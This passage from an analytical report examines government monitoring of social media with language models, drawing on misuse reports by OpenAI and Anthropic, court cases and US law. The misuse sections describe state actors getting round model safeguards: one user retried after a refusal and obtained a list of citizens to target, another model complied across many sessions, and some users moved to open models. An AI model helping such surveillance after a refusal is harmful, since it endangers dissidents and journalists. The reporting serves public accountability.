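ICE has used this kind of search against activists before. The Brennan Center describes how ICE used social media to follow Migrant Justice, a farm workers' group in Vermont, and to compile files on its members and locate them for arrest. ICE labelled two of the group's prominent activists "high-profile cases." The arrest of an activist who is in the country unlawfully may be lawful even if political speech drew ICE's attention.

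### Visas

People who need a visa can face consequences for posts that are not evidence of any crime. The State Department has told officials to revoke the visas of students engaged in what it calls "pro-Hamas" activity. In March 2025, it instructed consular officers to review student applicants' social media for links to terrorism. In September, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, it told them to take "appropriate action" over non-citizens' speech about his death. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* includes all three directives in a timeline.

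Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to find students whose visas it might revoke, in an effort called "Catch and Revoke." As with Zignal, "AI" could mean a language model that interprets posts or a much simpler search. The difference would matter to a student whose post condemned Hamas while criticising Israel, because a keyword search could easily flag it as support for Hamas.

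Screening then spread to other groups. According to a chronology by the ILRC, a legal organisation that supports immigrants, the State Department announced in June 2025 that it would review the online presence of all student and exchange visa applicants. It extended the review to certain skilled workers in December. Two days later, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that decides applications for residence and citizenship, announced a special vetting unit. In February 2026, USCIS obtained one-year approval to collect social media usernames from people applying to change their immigration status.

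The State Department's justification, quoted by the Arizona Daily Star, is that "every visa adjudication is a national security decision." Governments have more freedom to refuse a foreigner entry than to punish a resident, and a consular officer who overlooks a public declaration of support for an attack has made a serious mistake. But that freedom also makes errors hard to detect, because an applicant may be refused without learning which post caused the refusal or whether someone else wrote it.

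### Whether screening works

DHS has screened social media for more than a decade, but there is still little public evidence that this finds dangerous people. In 2017, its inspector general reviewed pilot programs at USCIS and ICE and found that they lacked criteria for measuring success. In one pilot, USCIS concluded that an automated tool was not a viable way to screen applicants and that people were better at finding the right accounts.

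The technology in that pilot is long out of date, so its poor results do not show that screening would fail today. But the inspector general's main criticism is about method and applies to any tool, because an agency cannot know whether to expand a program until it has decided what counts as success.

A second official test came in April 2021, when the White House office that approves government forms refused DHS's request to collect social media names from travellers and immigrants on a large scale. The office said DHS had not adequately demonstrated that the information would be useful. DHS could have answered with the number of threats that earlier screening had found and other checks had missed. The approval that USCIS received in 2026 changed the policy, but it does not by itself show that such evidence now exists.

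The newest claim that social media monitoring is useful comes from ICE's draft for deportation leads. ICE writes that earlier approaches without social media had "limited success" because people deliberately avoid being found. This is plausible, since someone who moves often may post photographs of a new home while every official database still lists an old address. ICE gives no figures, but it could get some by having two teams work on similar cases, only one of them using social media, and comparing how many people each team found and how many wrong addresses it supplied.

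Success at finding a known person would also be little evidence that monitoring can find unknown threats. An analyst looking for one man's address can confirm that it is his. A program that screens visa applicants' posts for signs of terrorism is looking for something very rare, and an applicant who is refused and never enters the country cannot prove the prediction wrong. The Brennan Center complains that DHS officials tell Congress how they use social media but rarely discuss how effective those uses are.

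### Measured chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or association because they fear being watched or punished. It is hard to measure because posts that people decide not to write leave no record. The best studies therefore look for changes in behaviour after people learn about surveillance.

In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014, before and after the June 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency. He chose the articles using a list of keywords that DHS had compiled for monitoring social media. Views fell by nearly 30 percent after the disclosures. Comparison groups of other articles did not show the same fall, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation.

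This is good evidence that publicity about surveillance can deter people from reading lawful material. It does not show how many people stopped out of fear, since some may have lost interest in the subject. Reading an encyclopedia is more private than posting under one's own name, so the effect on speech could be larger or smaller.

Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) tested speech more directly in *Under Surveillance*. She reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors online activity, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State. The reminder made participants who considered surveillance justified less willing to give an opinion when they thought most people disagreed with them. People who support monitoring may therefore also censor themselves because of it. The experiment measured what participants said they would do, and none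 of them risked losing a visa.

In October 2025, several unions sued over the government's monitoring of non-citizens' posts, and they surveyed their members. According to EFF, which represents the unions, more than 60 percent of United Auto Workers members who knew of the program said they had changed their social media activity, as did more than 30 percent of Communications Workers of America members who knew of it. Non-citizens, who have more to lose, reported changes at higher rates in both unions.

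These figures are probably too high for non-citizens in general. They cover only people who had heard of the program, and members who were worried about it had more reason to answer. The unions also wanted evidence for a lawsuit. But the large difference between citizens and non-citizens is consistent with fear of losing a visa being part of the cause, and even a much smaller share would mean many people were holding back lawful speech.

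ICE can't tell from its own reports whether a fall in the daily number of negative references means that people have come to like the agency more or have become afraid to criticise it.

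## State surveillance built with commercial language models

Much of the best evidence that governments use language models to watch their critics comes from the companies that sell the models. Requests to ChatGPT and Claude pass through the developers' computers, where investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic look for abuse. Both companies have published cases in which people linked to states used their models for surveillance.

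These cases differ in how far the users got. Some users only planned a system, for example by asking the model for a project proposal or a sales brochure. Others built one and had the model write the code. In the most serious cases, users were already running surveillance and gave the model real posts to analyse or real people to profile.

### OpenAI's cases from China

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users wanted sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant." According to the pitches, this tool searched posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed its findings to Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents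 monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

OpenAI could not verify the claims, and people selling a product have a reason to exaggerate. It had better evidence that someone was building the tool, because another account in the group used ChatGPT to fix code that appeared to run it. That code most often specified a small version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, to analyse the posts. The company saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and could not tell whether anyone had used it.

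In October 2025, OpenAI reported on the user who proposed the Uyghur travel-warning system and on another who wanted plans and promotional material for a social media "probe." The probe would supposedly scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content on behalf of a government client. The user never ran the monitoring on ChatGPT. Other users tried to investigate particular critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The models gave them only public information, which answered neither question.

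In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI judged that these users seemed to be acting individually, not as part of an institution's adoption of ChatGPT. However, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The status reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on local computers.

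The user mainly used ChatGPT for paperwork about operations that were already under way. One report mentioned a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents to pressure them. OpenAI found a site whose logo carried the name the user had given. It had already linked that site to a Chinese influence campaign in 2024. At least some of what the user described was therefore real, although the staff numbers come only from the user.

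OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (June 2026) reported on users whose vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system. They asked ChatGPT to outline software that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons," download their videos for analysis and send risk alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI could not determine which institution the users worked for.

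### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, has a chapter on surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. Most of them had gone beyond planning:

| Operation | What Claude did | Data | People targeted | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakana 360, Mali | Wrote software | Calls, texts and call records | Potentially anyone with a Malian phone number | Built, then deployed with other models |
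| Two Iranian security units | Built tools, analysed tweets | Tweets, social network identities | Iranians at home and opponents abroad | Building and running |
| Local police and state security, China | Searched a database, drafted reports, named targets | Posts, government records, websites | Petitioners, activists, dissidents abroad | Running |
| Religious affairs desk, China | Translated sources, wrote dossiers | Public material in several languages | Clergy, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong | Running |
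| "Public opinion" contractor, China | Scored news and posts, wrote briefings | 15 to 30 or more articles a day | Dissidents, minorities, foreign media | Running |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Profiled people, wrote and translated messages | WhatsApp and Telegram chats | Uyghur fighters and people with access to them | Running |
| S2T, a commercial vendor | Classified posts, wrote as invented people | Social media posts | Users in Iran and the Persian Gulf | Pilot |

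### Mali's phone networks

Lakana 360 shows how few people a state now needs to build a surveillance system. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering. The system takes in phone data rather than social media posts, and covers all three national mobile operators, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. It can recognise a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric registry.

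Claude wrote software for this system, but a different language model, running on local computers, analyses the intercepted messages and produces a dossier on any phone number an official enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude build the dossier component without a warrant check.

Mali's government is fighting an armed insurgency, and most states can intercept phone calls. To get a court order, an official must explain to someone outside the service why a particular person is a suspect. If no order is required, the official can get a dossier on a journalist as easily as on an insurgent. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures. Anthropic does not report how many dossiers the system has produced, or link any arrest to it.

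### Iranian units with a shared case system

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links with high confidence to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Both units fed data into a central case system called Arman. A person's file in Arman held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action."

One of the units used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it singled out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, about 17 a day. Enough staff could do that without AI, and Anthropic does not report how many of the profiles involved Claude.

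The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude mainly to write software. Its most important product was a Firefox extension disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times. A member of the unit used it to collect identities in bulk from major social networks. The unit also built tools to identify who was behind a messaging account or phone number.

### Chinese police, contractors and informants

Anthropic linked three operations to local police and state security in China. In one, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to collect posts, search a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. The unit tracked the X account "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher," which publishes protest footage from inside China. Separately, OpenAI found that its law enforcement user had described efforts to harass the same account.

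In another case, a state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad, then turned the procedure into a manual on using AI for this work. The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Organisers usually publish such details so that people can join, but a security service can use them to decide where to photograph or follow the marchers.

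The third involved a police academy student who asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance," the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but the student tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control." Control could mean stopping them from filing a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning, or monitoring their movements and messages. Anthropic does not report whether police acted on the list. Nobody has published a measure of how accurately a model picks such people, and accuracy is hard to define when the supposed offence is complaining to the government.

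Anthropic also reports that a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs, which once had many teams of analysts, now consists of one office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The detailed case study describes one operator running four streams of work and gives no earlier staff numbers, which weakens the report as evidence that language models remove the labour limit on spying. The dossiers covered people from Catholic cardinals to private citizens, and each listed weaknesses that officials might exploit.

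The "public opinion" contractor worked on a much smaller scale. One person could read 30 articles in a day, so Claude mostly saved the contractor the work of translating, scoring and rewriting them in official language. Anthropic has medium confidence that this was a contractor with government clients rather than a state agency.

Claude's closest involvement in a live intelligence operation was in Syria. A Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic took chats from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and had Claude search them for people who were short of money, disillusioned or separated from their families. Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The user offered to pay people to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army.

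China designates those units as terrorist groups, and any government would want to know about an armed group it considers a threat. But the user also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese authorities could pressure, and planned a campaign against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora. Anthropic judges, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

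### A private supplier

States can also buy this kind of analysis. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it links to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each answer. Researchers have tested this kind of attribute inference on Reddit users, but here it was part of a product that sorted people into supporters and opponents of a government.

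S2T's briefings were in formal Arabic and looked like government documents, which suggests customers in the Gulf. The user was preparing more than 255 fake social media accounts. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported that an S2T brochure offered to use fake accounts to infiltrate private groups and then compromise people's devices. Anthropic found no evidence that the customer had reached either stage before the ban.

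### Rules, refusals and bans

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits surveillance and profiling without consent, including scoring activists, journalists and dissidents or building dossiers on them. The company tries to enforce these rules by training Claude to refuse some requests, using automated detection to find suspicious activity, and banning accounts when its investigators confirm a violation. It also shares identifying details with other companies and the authorities where appropriate, and a tip from OpenAI led it to a network producing fake political posts in Kenya.

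Refusals worked best when users stated their purpose openly. Claude declined to help the user in Syria with covert interrogation or the mass production of fake identities, and it refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda. But it did not refuse many of their requests for surveillance software. Code for a database or a web page can look the same whether it is for a clinic or a secret police force. OpenAI describes a similar "gray zone," in which translating a text or modifying code could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

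The safeguards also failed when the purpose was clear. Anthropic acknowledges that in one of the Chinese police and state security cases, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention. The company says it is using the findings to develop new safeguards and train its models.

A ban is most useful before a system is finished. S2T was still running a pilot when it lost access to Claude, so the ban may have delayed or prevented harm to people. In Mali, the ban ended Claude's help with design and engineering but did not affect software the intelligence service had already installed. The service may find the system harder to repair or improve without Claude, though it could hire a programmer or use another model.

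Users can also switch models. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says some moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards or enforcement created too much friction. A company cannot block a government from using a model that runs on the government's own computers. The "Peer Review" tool appears to have relied on such a model from the start, so banning its developers from ChatGPT deprived them of help with brochures and code but not of the model that would read the posts.

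A refusal may not stop an operation either. In October 2025, the law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching posts online, but most had received no reactions.

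A banned organisation still has to rebuild its procedures around another model, possibly a weaker one, and the investigation behind the ban can expose its methods and targets. This could be a serious setback for a consultant working alone, but it will probably have little effect on a police force with hundreds of staff and its own models.

### What self-reporting leaves out

Almost everything known about these operations comes from the companies whose models were abused, and outsiders cannot read the conversations to verify their accounts. Other sources support some details. OpenAI matched parts of its user's reports to public posts and a public website, and S2T's work with Claude resembled the brochure that journalists had found three years earlier.

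The published cases cannot show how common state surveillance with language models is. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel activity and that its cases are not typical of misuse. OpenAI calls its October 2025 findings a limited snapshot. Neither company can count the operations it failed to detect or those that used only open-weight models.

The companies also have an interest in how the public sees these cases. OpenAI introduced its October findings with an argument for "democratic AI" and a reference to its submission on the US government's AI plans. Examples of Chinese abuse support that argument. They may still be accurate, but OpenAI's interest is a reason to want independent access to the evidence.

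Misuse reports also leave out surveillance that the company permits. If an agency stays within the terms of its contract, investigators have no violation to publish. The absence of US agencies from these cases is therefore not evidence that they avoid using commercial models to monitor people.

### The Citizen Lab proposals

Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, responded to Anthropic's findings in October 2026. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, call on leading AI companies to help curb repressive governments' misuse of American technology across borders. ECNL (2026), a European group that works on civil society law, defines digital transnational repression as states or their proxies using digital technology to monitor, intimidate or silence people across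 borders.

*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, describes the commentary's proposals in three areas: disclosure and notification, detection and refusal, and the preservation of evidence. The Chinese version, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), gives more detail. The researchers want companies to treat transnational repression as a threat category separate from domestic surveillance and influence operations, and to report it in a standard format. They praise the detail in Anthropic's reporting but point out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may face similar operations, and that outsiders cannot assess this without comparable reports.

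The researchers also want companies to warn the people targeted. Google and Apple already notify users targeted by state-backed attackers. But a dissident in a Claude user's dossier may never have used Claude, so Anthropic may have no way to reach that person. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities in a language and format they can understand. This could help a protest group take precautions, though a vague warning might also frighten people who can do little about it.

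The researchers advise companies to detect surveillance by looking for combinations of activities instead of obviously repressive words. A user who monitors social media, locates people, profiles their weaknesses and infers their politics is more suspicious than someone who does only one of these things. This approach would probably have flagged the S2T and Syria cases earlier. It would also flag some human rights investigators, who may monitor posts and locate suspected war criminals, so a company would need people to review the results. The company would also have to keep and analyse more of its users' conversations to see a combination that builds up over several weeks.

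Pundyk and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's report covers only what one company could detect over a short period and does not show that any of the reconnaissance led to a physical attack. As of November 8, 2026, the summary had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the proposals.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Repressive governments have mostly got around the companies' rules by hiding who they are or switching models. The US government instead demanded that a company remove its rules from a contract. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion on the dispute.

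In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. In March, the Pentagon declared the use of Anthropic's model Claude in its systems a supply chain risk and ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. Hegseth's January order also covered other suppliers, so they could expect the same demand.

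The Pentagon's practical argument is that the military needs software it can rely on. According to the court's account in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas. The court's majority accepted the democratic argument that the president and the defence secretary, not a supplier, should decide how to balance the risks.

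The argument for Anthropic's restriction is that requiring surveillance to be "lawful" may not limit it much. Existing rules may depend on agencies having too few staff to read everything they collect, and agencies can buy some personal data from brokers without a warrant. But a contract is also a weak protection, because it binds only one supplier and the Pentagon can choose another. The parties could also dispute when monitoring becomes "mass" surveillance, and the wording protects only Americans.

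Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that she found the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation." According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. But it bars the government from punishing Anthropic by ordering other agencies to cut ties with it or telling military contractors they cannot do unrelated business with the company.

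On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more AI regulation.

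On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. On November 20, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He bases his prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Both lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, so neither will settle whether the Pentagon may use another company's model for mass surveillance.

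## Limits in United States law

US law restricts the reading of public posts much less than it restricts what officials do with the results. An agency usually does not need a judge's permission to run a language model over public posts. It may need permission to demand records from a company, and it is not allowed to punish people for protected speech. These limits come from the First and Fourth Amendments, federal statutes, and some state and city laws.

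### Searches under the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police who search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause to expect evidence in a particular place. If an official's conduct does not legally count as a search, the amendment does not require a warrant or any suspicion. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court has decided whether conduct counts as a search by asking whether it intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

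Under *Katz*, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they knowingly expose to the public. An officer can read an open account, copy all its posts and give them to a model. Posts restricted to friends get little more protection, because any friend may show them to the police, and courts have generally let officers pose as friends online.

The third-party doctrine also removes protection from much of the information people give to companies. In the 1970s, the Court held that customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records or in the phone numbers they dialled, because they took the risk that the company would pass the information on. If courts applied that rule strictly to smartphones, almost everything on a company's servers would be unprotected.

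The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the government conducted a search when it obtained seven days of records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court reasoned that these records revealed far more than a list of phone numbers, and that customers had not really "shared" them with the phone company because they could hardly avoid creating them.

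The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this protection to much shorter periods. In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google first supplied anonymous records for 19 users within 150 metres of the credit union. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

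On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that police had conducted a search, even though the location records covered only two hours and Google held them. The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate. Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling, because most of the appeals judges had already concluded that the police relied on the warrant in good faith, which usually lets prosecutors keep the evidence. Since July 2025, Google has stored this location history on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The decision therefore matters more for what it implies about other data.

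### Whether inferring a home from posts is a search

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as creating a two-part test, under which data held by a company stays protected if it is highly sensitive and the user did not share it for the company itself to see or use. Private messages would probably pass this test, but a public post would not, because its author wanted other people to read it.

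The government's best argument is that inferring where someone lives from their posts does not intrude on anything. The writer published every word, and a detective who sees the slang word "jawn" and thinks of Philadelphia has only drawn a conclusion. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the justices split 5–4 over whether police needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house, but the majority accepted that an inference alone is not a search. A different rule would also be hard to apply, because judges would have to decide how many posts an officer may read before reasoning about them becomes unlawful.

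The best argument on the other side is that combining many public facts can reveal something private. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices concluded that tracking a car by GPS for weeks was a search, even though anyone can see a car on a public street. They reasoned that following someone for that long used to be so expensive that police rarely did it. The Court relied on the same reasoning in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. Reading ten years of comments by a million people was just as impractical before language models. The Court also noted in *Chatrie* that Google had not told users how precisely it would record their movements. Similarly, few people who write "jawn" realise that they are helping someone find their home.

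The government's argument seems stronger for a single person's posts. The Court distinguished *Chatrie* from an older case about a radio beeper in a car partly because the car had been in plain view on public roads. A public post is in plain view too. The model's estimate is also much rougher than a phone record. Cell towers placed the suspect in *Carpenter* within an area of at most four square miles. In Anthropic's test on tweets, the best model's estimate was within 20 km of the user's home half the time, and a circle of that radius covers about 480 square miles.

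The argument about combining public facts is stronger against a program that profiles everyone who posts. In *Chatrie*, the justices worried about a database that lets police look up anyone's past movements without first choosing a suspect. A searchable archive of inferred homes and habits could let them do much the same, but the Court has not said whether its reasoning extends to conclusions drawn from public text.

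Even if it did, many people would benefit little, because the usual remedy is to exclude the evidence from a criminal trial. That does not help people whom agents visit but prosecutors never charge.

### Threats, retaliation and anonymous speech

The First Amendment protects most criticism of the government, even when it is rude or exaggerated, but it does not protect true threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court considered the conviction of a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. The state had shown only that a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Court held that prosecutors must also prove that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he was aware others could regard his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway.

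A model that flags a post estimates how a reader will interpret it, which is weak evidence of what the writer was aware of. The football fan who wrote about burning down a stadium may have assumed everyone would recognise a joke. *Counterman* limits convictions, but police can begin investigating with much less evidence.

A separate federal statute makes it a crime to publish a federal officer's home address or personal phone number with the intent to threaten or intimidate the officer or to incite violence. The statute's list of restricted information does not include the officer's name, so naming an ICE agent in a post about an arrest does not by itself break this law.

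Officials also may not retaliate against people for protected speech. A person who sues must generally show that the speech led an official to do something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking. Monitoring records could help prove that connection, since a report that labels a post "negative" shows that the agency noticed the opinion. But under the Supreme Court's decision in *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), probable cause for an arrest usually defeats a claim that the arrest was retaliatory. People in the country unlawfully have even less protection, because under a 1999 decision they generally cannot resist deportation by arguing that officials selected them for their politics.

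The First Amendment also protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. When a company wants to unmask an online critic, many courts now require it to notify the critic and produce some evidence for its claim before a platform must reveal the name. A company that uses a language model to identify the critic from public posts bypasses this procedure, because it doesn't need a court order.

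### Suing over surveillance

People who object to monitoring often cannot get a court to consider whether it is legal. During the Vietnam War, the Army used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. Some of the people affected sued, arguing that the program discouraged them from speaking. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this discouragement alone did not entitle them to sue, and that they had to show a specific harm the program had caused or was about to cause.

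This rule is especially hard to satisfy when surveillance is secret. ICE does not directly notify people whose posts it collects, so most could not prove that the agency had a file on them. Even if researchers can measure a chilling effect across a population, that effect may not give any one person the right to sue.

In *UAW v. State Department*, a New York case, the unions that surveyed their members challenge the monitoring of non-citizens' posts. They point to the government's threats to revoke visas, which are more specific than a general fear of being watched. They also say the program harms the unions themselves, because members who have gone quiet online are less willing to take part in union activities. Their survey could help establish the kind of harm that was missing in *Laird*.

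*AAUP v. Rubio* concerned arrests and deportations, which are much easier to challenge than monitoring alone. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025 over what they called an "ideological deportation" policy. Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the government had violated the First Amendment by arresting, detaining and deporting non-citizen students and academics for their opinions.

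On January 22, 2026, the judge declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* quotes his finding that two cabinet secretaries had acted together to "chill protected speech." He also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge adverse changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court suspended that part of the order. Both sides appealed, and the appeal was still pending on October 29, when the government filed the brief posted on the Knight Institute's *Government's Response and Reply* (2026) page.

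In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled against both the laws behind such deportations and their use. *Federal court rules the statutes the Trump admin used*, from the free speech group FIRE, reports that the judge found the provisions Secretary of State Marco Rubio had relied on unconstitutional. The Free Speech Center's *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026) describes the effect on The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper where non-citizens had quit, refused assignments, withheld articles and asked the paper to take down published ones. Courts accept observable changes like these by particular people as harm more easily than a general feeling of unease.

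Cases over subpoenas to identify anonymous users can end before a judge rules. DHS demanded that Meta identify the people behind accounts that reported immigration raids in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania. ACLU lawyers asked a court to block the demand, and DHS withdrew it in January 2026. The government also withdrew a demand in 2017, when Twitter sued to avoid identifying an account critical of immigration officials. Withdrawal protects the user in that case but prevents a ruling that could restrain the agency in later ones. Few users who face such a demand have a lawyer ready to respond.

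### Files on protected speech

The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the files federal agencies may keep on critics. An agency may not maintain a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute or that person authorises it, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity." Agencies can exempt police databases from many of the act's other rules, but not from this one. But the act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so a student on a visa cannot rely on it.

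ICE's daily count of negative references probably does not break this rule if it contains no names, because a total does not describe an individual. A dossier on a citizen who has only criticised ICE would need the law enforcement exception. ICE could say it opened the file to find out whether the person was making a threat, which is reasonable when a post is ambiguous but much less so once an analyst has decided that the post is only an insult.

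Courts disagree about how long the exception lasts. In 2019, a federal appeals court in California ordered the FBI to delete a memo about an editor of the website Antiwar.com, because keeping it no longer served an authorised law enforcement activity. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., had taken a looser view in 1996, allowing an agency to keep a record that had been relevant when it was collected. The stricter rule would require ICE to delete many dossiers once it decided that their subjects posed no threat, while the looser one would let it keep them, even if a model had generated thousands from brief checks.

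### Government purchases of personal data

An agency can often buy information it would need a warrant to demand. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when phone companies and online platforms can give customers' records to the government, but it generally does not cover data brokers that buy location records from apps. *End-Running Warrants*, written before *Chatrie*, found that warrantless purchases did not violate existing statutes.

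According to Just Security, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from apps including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Agencies argue that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to hand over records, not when it buys them. They can also argue that an investigator looking for a murderer should be allowed to buy the same location history that an advertiser can.

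In *Government Purchases of Private Data*, Tokson (2024) considers much of the purchased data constitutionally protected, although most government bodies have treated buying it as lawful. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that *Chatrie* strengthens the case for protection. Someone whose flashlight app secretly sells their location has consented even less to sharing it than someone who turned on Google's location history, and paying the seller does not change what the user agreed to. ICE has argued that data linked to a phone's advertising number raises no Fourth Amendment concern. This is unconvincing because a few known places and times are often enough to identify the phone's owner.

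After *Chatrie*, the critics have the better argument about phone locations, because the Court based protection on how revealing the records are and whether the user really shared them. An agency could still reply that legal, widespread sales make the expectation of privacy less reasonable. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* says courts have not squarely decided the question. It is hard for them to do so because people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data. Litigation is also slow. The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after the police obtained their warrant.

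Congress could act sooner. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which contains similar limits, is pending.

For now, intelligence agencies mostly set their own rules. A 2024 policy calls for stronger protection of "sensitive" purchased data, but it lets each agency decide what is sensitive and does not specifically list location records. On June 5, 2026, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's rules on the use of AI in national security. The replacement policy requires these uses to respect civil liberties but does not specify how agencies should ensure this.

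### Foreign intelligence and searches for Americans

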